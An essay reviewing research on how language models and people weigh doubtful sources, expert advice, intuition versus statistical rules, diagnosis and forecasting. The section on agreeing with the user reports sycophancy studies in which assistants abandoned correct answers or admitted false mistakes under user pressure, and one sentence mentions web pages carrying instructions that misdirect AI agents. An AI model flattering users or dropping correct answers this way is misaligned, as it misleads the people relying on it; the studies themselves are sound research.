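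The models did much worse when information was repeated. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a conflicting table from social media, which they repeated in different ways. When two social media users each had their own copy of the table, the models' preference shifted towards social media by 34 percentage points on average, enough to make every model favour it. When a single user's table appeared twice, the shift was 30 points, although the second copy added no evidence. When the researchers named two users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government table. The models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people it came from, even though two people who agree are better evidence than one person who repeats a claim.

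Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in people, but the sizes of the two effects can't be compared. People in those experiments rated statements on a scale, often with some knowledge of the subject, while the models had only two tables and the names above them.

For most of these conflicts, the right response was that nobody could tell which table was correct. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, the three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of about 1% or less. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%, but this fell to an average of 46% when the tables had named sources. The models' direct answers about which source was more credible did not reliably predict their behaviour. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it acted on.

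Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original ranking. Extra training worked better. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when a government agency conflicted with social media. So developers can reduce this fault, and newer commercial systems may have less of it. The 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

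### Famous names and expert labels

Loru and colleagues' news-site experiment did not show how far a model's verdict on an article depends on the outlet's name. Liao and Cao (2026) tested this in *Brand-as-Memory* with models that read images. They made screenshots of six articles on uncontroversial subjects and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave odds of about 550 to 1 that the source was credible when the name was *The New York Times*, and about 100 to 1 against when it was the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. The model's ranking of the eight outlets mostly matched that of Media Bias/Fact Check, though it rated the *Daily Mail* too highly.

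Liao and Cao then wrote well-sourced and suspicious versions of the same articles. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as strongly as the quality of the sourcing, and the model still rated a suspicious article under a respected name as credible. They describe this as the source overriding the evidence. The article's named author had no such effect. But they asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and an outlet's reputation is a reasonable basis for answering that, even when one of its articles is poor. Asking whether the article's main claim was true would have tested the override better.

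Advice attributed to experts strongly influences language models even when it is wrong. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, 300 from each of three collections. They added a line to the prompt saying that the user had asked several friends, domain experts or other language models, who all gave the same answer. That answer was wrong half the time, regardless of who was said to have given it. The table gives the share of questions that the models got wrong. For questions asked without advice, it gives the range across the four models.

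| Questions | No advice | Nine language models, all wrong | Nine experts, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16% | 37% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 16% | 39% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 39% | 64% |

Nine friends had about the same influence as nine language models. The models give extra weight to sources labelled as experts, so they do not simply agree with any crowd, but they cannot tell when the label is false.

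It is unclear whether models give too much weight to agreement among experts. If nine independent experts are each right 80% of the time, each one who agrees should multiply the odds of their answer by 4, and all nine together by about 262,000, which is enough to overturn almost any opinion. In Llama 3.3 70B, the one model whose probabilities Bajaj and Tiganj could read, nine mistaken experts multiplied the odds of the wrong answer on the reading questions by about 2,900, roughly the weight that six such experts deserve. The main problem is that the experts existed only in the user's prompt, where anyone could have made them up. A doctor who heard that nine specialists disagreed with her would want to know who they were. On the reading questions, a careful reader also had reason to doubt the experts, because the passage containing the answer came with the question.

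People also conform to unanimous groups. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had all chosen the same wrong one. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, although they almost never made the mistake alone. They conformed much less when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that many of those who conformed had not changed their minds. A model has no embarrassment to avoid, so its conformity more likely reflects how it weighs the evidence.

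A single expert had far less influence. When Bajaj and Tiganj gave the four models opposite answers from one expert and one language model, the models changed their original answer on only about 7% of the reading and reasoning questions. More than 90% of those changes were towards the expert's answer.

### Agreeing with the user

The person asking the question can be an unreliable source too. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. When the user merely questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions.

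The researchers traced part of the problem to post-training. Human raters, and the automated raters that developers train to imitate them, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one that did not. So this fault comes at least partly from the human checking that is meant to correct for unvetted text. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

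In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues argued with three chatbots from 2024 about mathematical and medical questions. They argued for the correct answer when a chatbot began with a wrong one, and for a wrong answer when it began with the correct one. The chatbots switched to a correct answer in 44% of cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. A model that never changed its answer could not be misled in this way, but it could not be corrected either. Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient insists on antibiotics for a cold, and they sometimes give in, although unlike the chatbots they can examine the patient again.

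Text on a web page can also carry instructions that misdirect an AI agent, a weakness that people do not share in that form.

### The same arguments under different labels

These experiments tested only models, but Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models in *Label Over Logic?*. They recruited 505 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each participant read 32 comments on news articles about fairly neutral subjects and rated how logically accurate each comment was, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition or a hasty generalisation. Four groups of participants each saw a single label on every comment, which attributed it to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5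 rated the same comments under the same five conditions.

People rated sound comments about the same under every label, but they were much more lenient towards flawed comments when they believed a human had written them.

| Raters | Sound comments | Flawed comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 | about 1.4 |
| People, AI label | about 3.8 | 2.53 | about 1.3 |
| People, human label | about 3.8 | 3.35 | about 0.5 |
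| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The label "human with AI assistance" had almost the same effect as "human", and "AI with human assistance" had almost the same effect as "AI". Nahar and colleagues measured the label's effect with partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It was 0.44 for people, meaning the label accounted for roughly 44% of the differences among participants in how much lower they rated flawed comments than sound ones. For the models, it was below 0.01.

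Nahar and colleagues conclude that this bias is mainly a human weakness, and their results support this for these comments. But the gap between ratings of sound and flawed comments is the closest measure of discernment here, and it was larger for people who saw no label than for any of the models. The difference between people and Gemini may mean little, because raters can use a five-point scale differently, but the difference between people and the other two models is large. The models were more consistent than people but not clearly better at recognising a bad argument.

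Oddly, participants who saw no label rated flawed comments much as those who saw the "AI" label did. Most readers presumably assume that a person wrote a comment unless told otherwise, so the human label should have changed nothing. Perhaps readers in 2026 no longer assume this, or perhaps an explicit assurance makes people relax. The second explanation would fit the finding that participants who saw either of the two human-led labels finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28.

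The comparison also favoured the models because the labels had no bearing on the quality of the comments. All the comments came from people working with AI assistance, so ignoring the labels was the right policy. Bajaj and Tiganj's models changed their judgements a lot when the label was "expert", which seems more relevant to whether a claim is true. A model may respond similarly to the labels "human" and "AI" only because it has not learned to treat either as a sign of quality.

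Another comparison gave a different result. In *Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), Inyoung Cheong and colleagues had people and models rate the same news article. Both rated it lower when a note disclosed that the writer had used AI. Unlike the people, the models also favoured women and Black authors, but only when there was no such note. Models can therefore react to labels that people ignore, so it would be unwise to generalise from one set of comments.

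Confidence was not a useful guide for either people or models. People were about as confident when a labelled comment was sound as when it was flawed, averaging 3.9 out of 5. The models averaged between 4.0 and 4.7. People were more lenient towards hasty generalisations, while models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, so a person and a model might be able to catch each other's errors.

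### Tests on real falsehoods

Sources in laboratory studies are clearly labelled, whereas false stories on the web come with fake logos, partial truths and few reliable pages. The most informative recent test under those conditions is by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots debunked about three-quarters of false stories from China, Iran and Russia. It covered 15 stories, with one neutral question about each ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed it or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion.

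NPR counted only the worst failures when it compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically, so a single sound link was enough to pass. The chatbots still failed less often. But the comparison was with pages of links, and nobody measured what people would have concluded from them. A careful reader might have found the one sound link, while a hurried reader might have believed the headline above it. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". His impression as an experienced teacher is useful, but it is not a human score on these questions.

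The summaries that search engines display above their links did worse. They debunked most of the stories but left them unchallenged more often than the links did. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and were mostly wrong. These errors matter because people see the summaries without choosing to consult an AI, and Google's users cannot turn them off. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The sample was also small. A chatbot that gets 75% of 30 questions right has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the test cannot rank the chatbots.

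In one of the failures, Meta AI attributed a false report to the French magazine *Le Point*. The report, that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, came from a video that imitated the magazine and was spread by a network of pro-Russian sites. Meta AI noted only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. As in Liao and Cao's experiment, a trusted name had made the claim more believable, but here the trusted source had not made the claim. Many people would have made the same mistake, though a French reader who knew the magazine might have looked for the original article.

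The accuracy of AI tools seems to depend heavily on the supply of reliable pages. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. In the first few days after a false story appears, the people who invented it may have written nearly everything available about it.

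However, a chatbot can cite a bad source without accepting its claims. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. That figure could include answers that warned readers about the source. In NPR's test, for example, ChatGPT warned that the number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition appeared to come from Chinese state media.

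Forum AI also found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. Individual claims may be more reliable than this figure suggests, because longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 22 claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 36%. A single wrong claim may still mislead a voter who needs to know when the polls close. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so the figures also depend on how well that model recognises errors.

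Chatbots also make mistakes about stories that are still spreading. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims and fake content then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models gave it misinformation, before and after it published its own articles on them. These examples show that such errors still happen, but not how often.

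Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a later, more systematic benchmark, in which its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None of the chatbots repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their mistakes came more often from outdated information. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots gave a figure for the weekly asylum payment that was more than a year out of date. Some were right on some days and wrong on others about the year England last won a major football trophy.

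An out-of-date page may have been accurate when it was written, so fact-checking it during training would not have helped. People also rely on outdated information, especially about rates and rules that do not affect them. But few British adults could have missed a change of prime minister for two months, because they keep receiving news whether or not anyone asks them a question.

The health results sound much worse. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026. The researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots, and rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. They tested free versions in February 2025, so the results are old. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains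 that they also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overestimates how often ordinary users meet them. No doctors or members of the public answered the same questions, so the audit cannot show whether a chatbot is worse than the person someone might have asked instead.

A randomised experiment in Nature Medicine compared people using chatbots with people using whatever they normally would, mainly Google. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that more than 1,200 people in Britain, most without medical training, read an invented medical scenario and tried to decide what was wrong and what to do. Those with a chatbot identified the condition about 34% of the time, no better than the control group. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, and OpenAI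 has since retired the model it supplied. The experiment does not show how a chatbot and a person would each judge the same doubtful page. It does suggest that Google compares better with chatbots when a person reads the results than when researchers only score the links.

### Better evidence and second opinions

The obvious remedy is to give models better sources. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, describes research in which models that relied only on their training scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, the F1 score averaged over all possible verdicts. The scores were low partly because the models had to choose the exact grade on a scale with several steps between true and false. Extra reasoning raised scores by only 0.06. The greatest improvement came from giving the models evidence that people had already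 selected and checked. That is encouraging for a hospital with accredited guidelines, but it doesn't show how well a model would select the evidence itself.

Asking several models is another remedy, although models trained on the same web may share the same errors. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study from the fact-checking company Lenz with co-authors at Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, reports that five leading models did not all agree on 63% of 1,000 claims submitted by the company's users. Models can disagree this often even if each usually gives the most common verdict. If each did so independently 82% of the time, all five would agree on only about 37% of claims. Lenz also has an interest in finding that chatbots are unreliable, because it sells fact-checking. Still, so much disagreement means that a second chatbot will often provide a useful warning on difficult claims,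 though agreement between the two provides much less reassurance.

### The comparison that is missing

Models currently seem better than people at ignoring an irrelevant label on an argument, and a chatbot with web access was less likely than a page of search results to leave a false story unchallenged. Models can also find evidence that few people would find. Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had found a conspiracy theory's only refutation, which was in Turkish, and explained it to him in English. People seem better at keeping up with events. People can also question a source, and at least when arguments are unlabelled, they can tell good ones from bad about as well as the best of the three models Nahar and colleagues tested. Nobody has shown that either models or people are better overall at judging doubtful sources.

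To show this, researchers would have to give people and models the same pages, from sources of differing reliability. Suppose two pages give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. One source is right 80% of the time and the other 55%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree like this, the better source is right 77% of the time. A person or model that ignores the source and finds both pages equally convincing will be right half the time. The steadiness that helped the models in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would make them less accurate here.

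Some of the pages should be paraphrases of others, because models gave far too much weight to exact copies and nobody has tested people on the same material. The share of false pages should also be realistic. Half the comments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were flawed, so suspicion would help a reader more there than on most of the web. The people tested should include experts with time to check, as well as members of the public with only three minutes. A small version would need only some doctors, some chatbots and a set of search results that includes the two bixonimania preprints.

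## Whether experience and intuition improve decisions

A doctor who comes across the bixonimania preprints has years of practice that a chatbot lacks. Psychologists were testing whether such practice leads to better decisions decades before language models existed. They usually had experts and a simple formula predict the same outcomes, then checked which did better.

### Experts against simple rules

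The sociologist Ernest Burgess ran the earliest known test in the 1920s, using records from the Illinois parole board. He scored each prisoner on 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, with a point for each favourable one. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. According to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, prison psychiatrists who also made predictions about the men did slightly better than the points system at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the points system gave a prediction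 for everyone.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By his count, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one, and that one result turned out to have come from a statistical error. In a typical study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using aptitude scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and their own interview with each student. A formula that used only one aptitude score and the school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

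Another study tested predictions of how 343 schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock treatment, using five outcome categories that ranged from full remission to no improvement. A 30-item scale predicted the right category for about 81% of patients, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. Many of the items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form in ordinary practice, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined them.

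Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those made by rules. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, rules did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found that rules won 64, experts won 8, and 64 were near-ties. A win required a difference about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the rule used and more, so the near-ties are weaker evidence for expert judgement than they appear.

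People with many years in the job did worse than the rules by about as much as beginners did. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, where most people would expect intuition to help. The eight studies in which experts did better than the rules had no subject or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect that chance and the extra information explain these results.

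The results for hiring are similar. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared formulas with people who used their own judgement to combine the same kinds of information about applicants. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance and the people's had 0.28, even though some of the people knew the job and the organisation well. The formulas' correlation was more than 50% higher, but they still accounted for only about 19% of the differences in performance (the square of the correlation), compared with about 8% for the people.

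### Bias and noise

In a later article, Kuncel, Klieger and Ones (2014), in *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct*, blame distraction and inconsistency. An applicant's stray remark impresses the people hiring, who then give the same test score more weight for one applicant than for another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation noise, and in their book *Noise* (2021) they use a standard formula to compare it with bias:

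Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the average judgement is from the truth. Noise is the standard deviation of judgements about the same case, which is roughly how far a typical judgement falls from their average.

Suppose a patient will need 20 days in hospital. If an expert could estimate the stay many times without remembering her earlier answers, her estimates might average 22 days and typically miss that average by about 6 days. Her bias is 2 days and her noise is 6, so her mean squared error is 4 + 36 = 40. A crude rule that gives 24 days every time has twice the bias but no noise, so its mean squared error is 16. The rule would need a bias of more than 6.3 days to do worse than the expert.

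Lewis Goldberg found evidence for this explanation in 1970. He took 29 clinical psychologists who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements. Most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they were based on, even though they drew on no other expertise, because they applied each psychologist's general policy consistently. The chess models in *Transcendence* outperformed the players they imitated for much the same reason.

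Averaging several experts' estimates can also reduce noise without a machine. If the experts have the same bias and their noise is independent, averaging divides the noise² term by the number of experts. The average of three experts would have an error of 4 + 12 = 16, the same as the rule, and the average of four would have a lower error. It is therefore much harder for a machine to outperform a panel than a single tired doctor, though panels cost more.

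A hospital that uses one model for every patient repeats the same bias each time, whereas the different biases of a hundred doctors partly cancel out across a hospital. Because the model's errors are correlated, they may do more harm than their size in any single case would suggest.

### A contest that suits the rules

Recht accepts Meehl's result but argues that the terms of the comparison almost guaranteed it. Each question had a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. The information had to be in a form that a machine could use, and humans and machines were judged by how well they did on average.

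Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 80 of them will stay out of trouble. A rule based on those records must make the same prediction for everyone, so the best rule predicts success for all of them and is right 80 times. A psychiatrist who tries to pick out the 20 failures but cannot tell them apart from the others will be right 68 times on average, for 64 of the successes and 4 of the failures. To beat the rule, she has to notice something that the records leave out, and more than half of the prisoners she picks must fail, compared with one in five of the whole group.

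Recht's conditions explain the result more than they undermine it, because many real decisions meet them. A parole board, for example, answers the same question about thousands of prisoners, and a more accurate board keeps fewer harmless people in prison. But the conditions exclude much of what experts do. Meehl himself thought open-ended questions needed an expert, and "What is wrong with this patient?" is open-ended until someone has listed the possible diagnoses.

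*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues that experts supply knowledge that no table of past frequencies contains, but that a rule should combine it. In one of its two studies, formulas built only from clinicians' hunches about what matters did well against formulas fitted to data. In the other, judges' overall judgements were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements. The electroshock scale also relied on people to supply the information and a rule to combine it. Experience seems to help people notice information more than it helps them combine it.

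### The broken leg

Meehl gave an example of when to override a rule. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a rule based on his record predicts that he will go this Friday. But anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he won't.

But people also see exceptions where there are none. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays Glotz has a broken leg on 10 and stays at home, and goes on 90% of the rest. A rule that always predicts a visit is right 891 times. A friend who overrides it only for the broken leg is right 901 times. If the friend also overrides it on 50 other Fridays because Glotz looks tired, and tiredness makes no difference, the total falls to 861. Each needless override lowers the total by 0.8 on average, so 13 of them are enough to cancel the gain from the broken leg.

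Overriding a rule is justified when a new fact is missing from the rule's data, is easy to confirm and nearly settles the outcome. For example, a doctor would be justified in overriding a rule that recommends a drug to which the patient is severely allergic, but not in overriding it because of a feeling that the patient is somehow different. Meehl noted that anyone who thinks they are good at spotting exceptions can keep a record of their overrides and count how many were right.

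### Mixed results in medicine

Doctors do better in these comparisons than most of Meehl's experts did. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies that tested doctors' judgment and a diagnostic rule on the same patients, giving 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. They measured missed diagnoses as the share of people declared free of the disease who actually had it. That share was similar for doctors and rules in 36 comparisons, and in 9 of those the rule also gave fewer false alarms. The share was higher for the rule in 8 comparisons, and the rule gave fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. It was lower for the rule in 2 comparisons, but the rule gave more false alarms in both, so no rule was better than doctors on both measures.

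Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect where each side set its threshold for calling someone ill. This response bias also separated Reader A from Reader B earlier. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does. The doctors may also have done well because they examined the patients themselves, and because in acute medicine they soon learn whether they were right.

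Researchers built all these rules from records of past cases with known outcomes, using factors that experts had chosen. A language model learns from web text, which is not a sample of cases and often leaves out how a case ended. Research in Meehl's tradition therefore weakens the claim that intuition beats calculation, but it doesn't show that a model trained on unvetted text would beat intuition.

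A language model is also better than a formula at handling unusual facts, such as a broken leg. The formula for predicting cinema visits has no variable for a fracture. A model can take one into account because its training text covers broken legs, but only if someone mentions the fracture. The model also loses some of the consistency that made the formula good, since rewording a question can change the answer.

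### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein studied firefighters and other experts whose quick judgements were often right, while Daniel Kahneman studied people whose confident judgements were wrong. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), they agreed that intuitive judgements can be trusted only when two conditions are met. The environment has to be regular enough that the signs a person can observe are reliably connected with what happens next, and the person needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A person's confidence doesn't show whether these conditions are met, because people feel confident either way.

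Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for some of their judgements. Infection in newborns has regular signs, and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse's suspicion was right. Kahneman and Klein describe interviews with nurses who had recognised dangerous infections before the tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The interviewers asked about particular babies and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a model trained on everything then in print might have got those backwards. But the interviews relied on incidents the nurses remembered, and there is no count of false alarms. Once the list was published, a model could learn from it some of what the nurses had known by intuition.

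A stock picker gets feedback every day but can learn little from it because the market is too irregular. If a sign reliably predicted higher prices, other traders would act on it until it stopped working. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes analysing eight years of results for 25 investment advisers at one firm. If skill mattered, advisers who did well in one year should have tended to do well in others, but the average correlation between years was 0.01.

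People can learn the wrong lesson even from prompt feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who felt his patients' tongues to predict who would develop typhoid. His predictions were often correct because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

A language model gets more practice than any nurse, and its feedback in pretraining is immediate because each prediction is compared with the actual next token. But that feedback only shows what someone wrote, so the model develops excellent intuition about text, which is as reliable as the text itself. A published case report usually gives the diagnosis near the end, so a model that learns to predict it also learns something about disease. A blog post about fluoride includes no such outcome to learn from. Post-training on mathematics and code fully meets both conditions for developing good intuition,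 since the rules never change and a program checks each answer. Human raters also give prompt feedback, but on whether an answer seems good. A model's intuition should therefore be most trustworthy where outcomes are checkable or well recorded, and least trustworthy where people write a great deal and nobody finds out who was right.

### Diagnosis on paper

Language models have diagnosed written cases more accurately than doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into diagnostic exercises. Each exercise began with a short description of the patient, and the doctor or system could then ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model got about 80% right, while the 21 American and British doctors who took part averaged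 20%.

The doctors could not use search engines or reference works, or consult colleagues, and all of them were generalists, whereas such patients would normally see a specialist. The journal also chooses cases because they are unusual, which rewards wide reading more than years of seeing common illnesses.

The doctors had only the text of each case. They could not see a patient's colour or hear how they breathed, so the exercise removed much of what experience might add. It also gave the machine some help from human judgement, because a physician who already knew the diagnosis had written each case and chosen which findings to mention, whereas an ordinary patient's story includes many details that turn out not to matter.

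Ordinary records are a harder test. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians, using the records of fewer than 80 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. At triage, when the records contained very little, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in about two-thirds of cases, and each physician did so in about half. By the time the patients were admitted to a ward, the better physician was only a few percentage points behind the model.

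The study used real patients' records, which nobody had tidied up for teaching. But the two physicians read the same records as the model and never met the patients. The triage nurse and emergency doctors who met them had already decided what to write down. The study is therefore good evidence about interpreting a record, but little evidence about deciding what to put in one. It is also small enough that luck could account for some of the gap.

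### Diagnosis with patients present

Performance drops sharply when the information comes from a person who doesn't know what is relevant. In the Nature Medicine experiment, members of the public using a chatbot identified the condition only about a third of the time. When researchers gave the same models the written scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Many participants left out details that mattered or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer. Doctors ask about missing details because they have seen the consequences of not asking. The participants were also imagining their illnesses, so they couldn't check their own symptoms to answer a follow-up question.

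Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a model that asks patients questions by text chat. In Nature in 2025, Tao Tu, Anil Palepu and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care doctors in consultations with actors trained to play patients. Specialist physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses as more accurate, but the doctors were at a disadvantage because they rarely consult by text chat.

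*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026) tested AMIE in a Boston clinic, where it interviewed about 100 real patients before their appointments while a physician watched for safety problems. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. In a blind comparison, physicians rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about equal overall to those of the clinic's doctors, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

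That difference could reflect knowledge that never reached the chat. The doctors could examine the patients, and they knew which tests the clinic could do that day and perhaps which patients would never come back for a second visit. None of this requires deep intuition. A system with access to the clinic's schedule and records could learn part of it, though what a doctor feels when examining an abdomen is harder to convey in a chat. The study was designed to show that AMIE could work safely in a clinic where doctors still saw every patient, so it cannot show how patients would have fared with AMIE alone.

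A current model may well reason about the symptoms of the patient with sore eyes as well as a doctor would, if the patient reports the right ones. But he may not mention that only one eye hurts in bright light, a symptom that would worry a doctor much more than general soreness.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of judgement because neither people nor machines can look up the answer. Many early claims that models had caught up with expert forecasters came from tests on questions whose answers were already known, with later information supposedly hidden from the model. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that such tests are unreliable because information about the outcome tends to leak in. In one of them, a model beat a crowd of human forecasters only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to the model's forecasts but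 not to the crowd's.

Live forecasting contests avoid the problem of leaked answers because the events haven't happened yet. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants had to predict, for example, the price of crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Metaculus (2026) describes the Cup as mainly a contest for people, which bots may enter but without winning prizes. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

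The result was somewhat surprising, since Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that summer's Cup at 15%, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* noted in July. The article also shows how much luck is involved, since only two of the spring Cup's top ten finishers were in the summer Cup's top ten at that stage. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour.

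Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions where the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A negative score means the professionals did better. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the last column converts them as if every question had been yes-or-no.

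| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower than the professionals |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The two results from 2026 are too close to distinguish from a draw. According to Metaculus, the professionals scored better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in spring, but the bots often won by larger margins. The professionals still did better in individual comparisons, with nine of the ten beating every individual bot in spring and four of the ten doing so in summer.

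Averaging improved the bots' scores, as expected from the formula for bias and noise. In spring the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Adding weaker bots eventually made the teams worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The professionals apparently knew little relevant to these questions that the bots could not read. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that he used to think people had an advantage because experience gave them a feel for how things usually go. He now suspects that people often use such judgement in place of research they have no time to do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. His link to the company is a reason for caution,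 but the 2026 scores support his view.

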